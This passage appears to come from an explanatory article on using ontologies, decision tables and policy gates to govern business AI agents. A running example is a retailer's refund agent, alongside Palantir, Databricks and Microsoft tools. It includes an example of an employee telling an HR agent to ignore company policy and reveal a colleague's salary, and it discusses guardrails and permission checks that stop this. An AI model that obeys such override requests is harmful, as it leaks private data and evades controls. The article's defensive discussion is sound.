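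In Snowflake's design, each area of the business has a steward who approves its definitions. Other people can suggest changes, but agents keep using the approved version until the steward accepts a new one. This arrangement would also suit rules that limit an agent. The refund agent needs to read the 500-euro limit, but only the head of customer service should be able to change it.

A company can also define too many concepts. Thoughtworks advises managers to list the specific questions that their systems cannot answer today, and to tie each one to a decision or a sum of money. The company then leaves out, for now, any concept that doesn't help answer one of those questions. For example, the question "Which refunds above 500 euros went out without an approval?" requires definitions of refunds, amounts, approvals and managers, but not of shop leases.

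### Matching records that refer to the same thing

Thoughtworks considers the definitions the easier part. Filling the graph with real data and maintaining it takes more work, and much of that work is entity resolution, or deciding which records refer to the same person or thing.

Comparing every record with every other is rarely practical. For example, 100,000 customer records form almost 5 billion pairs. Software therefore sorts the records into groups first, such as by postcode, and compares only records in the same group. With 1,000 groups of 100 records each, about 5 million pairs remain. But the software then never compares two records of the same customer if one has the wrong postcode.

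A common method then gives each field a weight:

```
weight = log2( how often this result occurs for the same person
               / how often it occurs for different people )
```

Suppose the retailer has one record for "A. Weber" and another for "Anna Weber". The shares below are invented:

| Field | Result | Same person | Different people | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 6.6 |
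| Street address | Agrees | 0.80 | 0.01 | 6.3 |
| Email | Differs | 0.40 | 1.00 | −1.3 |

The total is 11.6. If the software merges all pairs that score above 10, it will merge these two. But "A. Weber" could be Anna's daughter Alina, who lives at the same address and uses her own email.

The harm from a wrong match depends on the rule that relies on it. If the retailer allowed refunds to any account a customer had used before, a false merge could send Anna's money to Alina. A missed match would matter more for a limit of three refunds a year, because a customer with two records could get six. The retailer could merge only pairs with very high scores and have an employee check the uncertain ones. It should keep the original records and store each match as a separate link, so that someone can undo a wrong match.

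Links between systems need similar care. Thoughtworks points out that a shared `customer_id` column only suggests that two tables can be joined, and recommends labelling the link as inferred until someone verifies it. If the retailer's online shop and its tills each number their customers from 1, customer 1042 is a different person in each system. A query joining the two tables would mix up the two people's purchases without raising an error.

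The systems may also store the same thing in incompatible ways. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, expects such problems to slow adoption of Microsoft's new ontology tools. It argues that few companies have a well-designed data model. It also argues that even a carefully written definition of "customer" can conflict with an existing system over something as trivial as the number of address lines.

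### Experts, automatic extraction and three Databricks tools

A company can have experts write its ontology or let software extract one from existing data and everyday work. Databricks offers tools for both, which Thoughtworks compares:

| Tool | Where the definitions come from | Suits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Ontology | Software extracts them from dashboards, queries and other assets | Quick answers to business questions | Public preview |
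| OntoBricks | Experts design them or import an industry standard | Formal reasoning in regulated fields | Experimental |
| Ontos | Owners record them in a business catalogue with data contracts | Companies that lack clear ownership | Experimental |

According to Databricks' *Genie Ontology* documentation, the first tool stores what it learns as short snippets, such as a definition of an active user. Each snippet gets an authority score based on its source, how often people use it and how recent it is. A company using the tool can also define and certify its own terms, which generally take precedence over learned snippets on the same topic. Answers cite the snippets behind them, so a user can check which definition the agent used.

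Software that learns from everyday work can also learn people's mistakes. If most of the retailer's old dashboards count store credit as a refund, a snippet with that definition could get a high score. Thoughtworks warns that the most-used dashboard is not always the correct one. The problem is worse for rules. If employees routinely send refunds to whatever account the customer names, their work doesn't reflect the account rule, and the software may learn the violation instead.

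Employees can't edit a snippet directly. They have to correct the source or define the term formally. Users normally see only snippets from data they are allowed to open, but Databricks makes snippets from external sources, such as another vendor's reporting tool, available to every user in the account. The retailer should therefore not import its definition of a suspicious customer from an external source.

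Genie Ontology automatically maintains only its learned snippets, although Thoughtworks praises it for maintaining itself. People still have to update the certified definitions. Because these usually take precedence, an outdated one could override a correct definition that the software learned more recently. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said that the company had not "completely solved context", TechTarget reported.

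Experts can explain a rule that nobody follows, but they are slow. According to Thoughtworks, ontology specialists rarely know the business, employees rarely know formal modelling, and interviews between them lose information. It suggests that a language model draft definitions from database schemas and internal documents, and that experts correct the draft. *Fabric IQ*, a guide by the consultancy element61 to a similar Microsoft product, also recommends a thorough human review of any ontology that software generates from existing reports.

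Pan and colleagues' system became less accurate when it had to build its own ontology, but that result does not measure the share of false statements in an automatically built ontology or graph.

A company can estimate that share for its own graph. If an employee compares 200 randomly chosen triples with their sources and finds 10 errors, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. The risk of error grows when an agent has to follow several links to answer a question. If each link is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a path of three links is correct only 86% of the time. Sampling triples does not reveal missing facts, so the employee also has to sample documents and check whether the graph contains the facts in them.

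### Testing a change and retiring a rule

If the retailer lowers the approval limit from 500 to 400 euros, a typing error in the new rule could block every refund or allow them all, so it needs to test the rule before the change takes effect. Thoughtworks recommends a set of business questions with known answers, stored with the definitions they depend on. The tests should check both the answer and how the agent reached it, for example whether it used the approved definition. If two definitions conflict, the correct result is a warning instead of a number presented as certain.

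For the gate, the retailer can store calls with known decisions. All the orders below arrived within the last 30 days:

| Proposed call | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of 400 euros to the paying account, no approval | Allow | Allow |
| Refund of 450 euros to the paying account, no approval | Allow | Hold |
| Refund of 800 euros to another account, approved | Reject | Reject |
| Refund of 300 euros, paying account missing from the order | Reject | Reject |

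It can also run the new rule over last month's calls without enforcing it. Only decisions on unapproved refunds above 400 and up to 500 euros should change, so any other difference points to a mistake.

Thoughtworks also suggests tying agents that make high-risk decisions to a numbered release of the approved definitions. An auditor can then compare a payment with the rules in force that day. The retailer has to decide how to handle calls that are waiting when a new release takes effect. If the agent proposes a 450-euro refund just before midnight and the limit drops at midnight, the gate could apply the old limit or the new one. Rechecking the call under the new limit is safer.

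Deleting an old definition can silently disable a rule. If someone removes the class `LargeRefund` from the ontology, a SHACL shape that requires an approval for large refunds has nothing left to check and reports no violations. Before retiring a class, the retailer should list every rule, tool and query that uses it, move them to the replacement and rerun the tests. It should also keep the old version for as long as anyone might dispute a payment made under it.

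### Palantir's action types

Commercial platforms differ most in what happens when an agent tries to act on the model of the business. Palantir's Foundry ties actions closely to that model. Palantir's *Action types* explains that the company's Ontology maps business concepts to actual data, and that users change those data by submitting actions. Each action type can have conditions attached.

Palantir's *Submission criteria* gives the example of an airline changing the aircraft on a flight. The person submitting the change must belong to the flight controllers group, and the aircraft's record must show that it is in operation. If either condition fails, the user sees an error message and cannot submit the change.

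In simplified form, the retailer's version might be:

```
action         Issue refund
parameters     order, amount, account

submit only if all of these hold:
   order > paidFrom   is   account
   any of:
      amount            is at most   500
      user's groups     include      "refund managers"
```

The first condition reads the paying account from the order's record, so the agent cannot supply a false one. The Cedar rule in Amazon's AgentCore could not do this without extra software. If a Palantir condition tests an attribute that the user cannot access, the condition fails, which is the safe result, whereas Cedar skips a rule that causes an error.

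The second condition is risky because it checks who submits the action, not whether that person has reviewed the refund. If the retailer let its agent work under a manager's login, every refund would meet the condition. The agent needs its own login, and the approval should be recorded as a fact about the particular refund.

Each action type also has its own criteria, so the retailer would have to add the account rule to every action that returns money, whereas in an ontology of actions like SecureGARD's, several tools can inherit one rule. Palantir also lets companies allow edits to some objects outside actions, subject to other permissions. For refunds, the retailer should allow edits only through actions, because the criteria don't apply to edits made outside them.

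Developers who connect an agent through Palantir's programming interface have to check the validation result in each reply to find out whether an action took effect. Palantir warns in its documentation that the usual success code, 200, means only that the server received and processed the request. An application that checked only the code could tell a customer that her refund was on its way when the action's criteria had blocked it.

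After an action, Palantir's Foundry saves the latest version of the changed data in a "writeback dataset", which shows, for example, the current state of an order. To justify a payment, an auditor would also need the order's earlier state, the approval and the version of the criteria that applied.

### Microsoft's separate products

Microsoft divides the same work among several products, with the ontology held in Fabric IQ. *What's next for Fabric IQ Ontology* (chafia, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Fabric community site, describes rules that start an alert or an automated action when the data meet a condition. In one of Microsoft's examples, a retailer receives an email when a freezer stays too warm for a sustained period. Microsoft describes this rule as "enforced in real time", but the email goes out after the freezer has become too warm, whereas a refund gate has to act before the payment.

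The same post announced that an "Operations Agent" would soon be able to use the ontology's definitions, rules and actions when deciding what to do. A company still needs a check outside the model to make sure that the agent follows those rules.

Microsoft offers such checks in Foundry, its platform for building agents. *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* (gjayadev, 2026), a November post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, divides agent governance into four questions: which principles an agent must obey, which knowledge it may trust, which model should handle a request, and what the agent decided and did. For the first, the post recommends guardrails. An administrator chooses a risk, where to check for it (the user's message, a proposed tool call, the tool's result or the final reply), and what to do when the check finds it. None of the set-up steps in the post involves an ontology.

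In the post's example, an employee asks a human-resources agent to ignore company policy and retrieve a colleague's salary. A guardrail could detect the unsafe request, inspect the proposed call to the salary system, or remove the figure from the reply. gjayadev also describes Foundry IQ, a shared collection of company documents that can check the user's permissions when an agent searches it. In the salary example, this permission check protects better than a guardrail, because the agent never receives the document and so can't reveal it.

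How far a company can rely on a guardrail depends on how the guardrail reaches its decisions. According to Microsoft, the engine underneath Foundry's guardrails uses fixed rules, classifiers and judgements by language models. An administrator can read a fixed rule and predict its decision, whereas a classifier or a language model can misjudge cases unpredictably. The retailer should therefore use a fixed rule to enforce its account rule, while a classifier may be the best available check for abusive language. Microsoft also publishes a separate open-source toolkit, which it says adds deterministic policy enforcement to agents (Microsoft, 2026).

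InfoQ (2026) describes a Microsoft governance architecture in which audit processes turn operating data into evidence for compliance and investigations. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) describes a screen that shows whether every control is in place across a company's agents. The screen would reveal an agent deployed without a guardrail, but not a mistranslated rule. For example, it would miss the basic economy rule that blocked permitted cabin changes in the NOMOS test, because that rule was in place and working as written.

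### A graph database as context

Neo4j, which sells a graph database, describes a narrower role for its product. Its material on working with Databricks presents the graph as a "reasoning layer" that stores relationships and lets agents follow them quickly. The retailer could use it to find every refund connected to one bank account. But giving an agent that information doesn't stop a payment, so the retailer would still put a gate in front of the payment function.

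Neo4j also suggests that companies validate new relationships that agents discover and write them back to the graph. Validation is important because a false `paidFrom` link that an agent took from an email would defeat the refund gate.

### Surveys and customer stories

Vendors often support their case with surveys. DQ Channels' *Snowflake builds its agentic enterprise around trusted AI agents* (2026) reports that 55% of executives named a lack of business context as the main reason for poor insights from AI agents. The figure comes from an MIT Technology Review report sponsored by Snowflake, which sells products that provide business context. The survey also records only what executives believe and doesn't test whether an ontology solves the problem.

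The article also mentions two customers. Shelter Mutual, an insurer, reported eight AI agents in production, and Kargo pointed to better visibility into its agents' costs. Neither example includes a baseline, a time period or a measured change in errors.

Useful evidence would compare the same work with and without the control. The retailer could run its gate in log-only mode for a few weeks to find false rejections and then switch it on for a random half of refund requests. It would measure wrong payments, valid refunds that the gate refused, and staff time per request. Comparing one month with the next would be less reliable because the retailer might change its model or policy in between.

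Such a test can take months because wrong payments are rare. If 1% of refunds are wrong without the gate and 0.5% are wrong with it, the retailer needs about 4,700 refunds in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At 100 refunds a day across both groups, this would take about three months. Someone without a stake in the result should decide which payments were wrong, preferably without knowing which group they came from.

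### How much structure a company needs

Many people who advise companies on AI want them to build richer models of their business. Forrester's *Build Meaning Before Machines* describes knowledge graphs as the goal and suggests a simpler "data graph" as a step towards them. Arun Ulag, a Microsoft executive, told VentureBeat that upgrading existing data models to ontologies lets a company connect data across its whole business. Info-Tech Research Group goes further, arguing that companies could use Microsoft's ontology to enforce rules on agents, because they can write those rules into it.

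Thoughtworks advises companies to build the least structure that solves a problem they have agreed to pay for, and to put many operating rules in a policy engine. Vendors' product designs mostly support this advice. Microsoft places its guardrails outside the Fabric ontology. Snowflake's ontology stores the formula for net revenue but leaves the calculation to another product, and a separate gateway authorises tool calls. Palantir is a partial exception because its submission criteria use facts from the Ontology to block actions directly, though the criteria themselves are fixed checks.

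Companies can also write business rules as a decision model. *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures* (Porcelli, 2026) recommends DMN, a standard for writing decisions in a form that software can run and business staff can read. The retailer's approval limits could be a table with one row for each combination of amount and product. The head of customer service could change a limit herself, and the gate would apply the new row.

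The time needed for upkeep is a good reason to start small. If the retailer has 200 definitions and an owner spends half an hour reviewing each one every three months, the reviews take 400 hours a year, not counting time spent settling disagreements. Thoughtworks claims that an ontology without an owner and regular reviews goes stale within two quarters. It gives no data for this, and the real time surely depends on how quickly the business changes, but it is plausible that a neglected ontology goes stale. A stale rule in a gate does more harm than a stale paragraph in a manual because it affects every payment.

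Thoughtworks also describes how large projects fail after about a year because teams try to model the whole company before delivering anything. It says a conventional project needs 12 to 24 months to show value, while each round of its own approach takes four to eight weeks. This comparison favors its own approach because one round covers a single use case and a conventional project covers the whole enterprise. Thoughtworks names no failed projects and gives no failure rate. It also sells advice on this kind of work and uses OntoBricks with clients, so it has an interest in promoting ontologies and in limiting their scope.

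Too little structure has costs of its own. If the approval rule applies to 40 tools and each has a separate copy, lowering the limit means 40 edits, and one forgotten copy leaves a gap. With a shared class of actions, the retailer makes one edit. The table below gives the simplest structure that would probably meet each of the retailer's needs:

| Need | Simplest structure |
|---|---|
| Two departments get the same refund total | A shared measure in a semantic layer |
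| Refunds go only to the account that paid | A gate that looks up the order |
| Approval limits vary by product and change often | A decision table that the gate reads |
| One approval rule covers dozens of tools | An ontology with classes of actions |
| An auditor finds every payment that relied on a false record | A graph with provenance links |

The retailer in the refund example has three rules and a few tools, so it needs only the first two or three rows. A bank with hundreds of payment tools could justify the fourth. Both might want the last row, because an audit trail is useful even when the rules are simple. Improving the model's answers is a weaker reason to build an ontology, since the FAOS experiment found no clear advantage over well-written text in the prompt.

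Starting small is safer if the company can move its definitions later. A product described as having an "ontology" may not allow this. Gschwend (2026) wrote on a W3C mailing list that his impression was that neither Fabric IQ nor Palantir uses the word to mean an ontology in the W3C's formats, though he had not worked with Fabric IQ. If he is right, a company could not simply load its SHACL rules into either product. Vendors have begun to address part of this problem through Apache Ossie, a project for exchanging definitions between platforms so that a measure defined in one vendor's product also works in another's. Snowflake (2026) reports that Microsoft joined the project in October 2026. A shared format for measures would let the retailer move its refund total, but probably not the conditions that block a refund. The retailer should therefore keep those conditions in plain language outside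 the platform, along with the test cases and their expected decisions.
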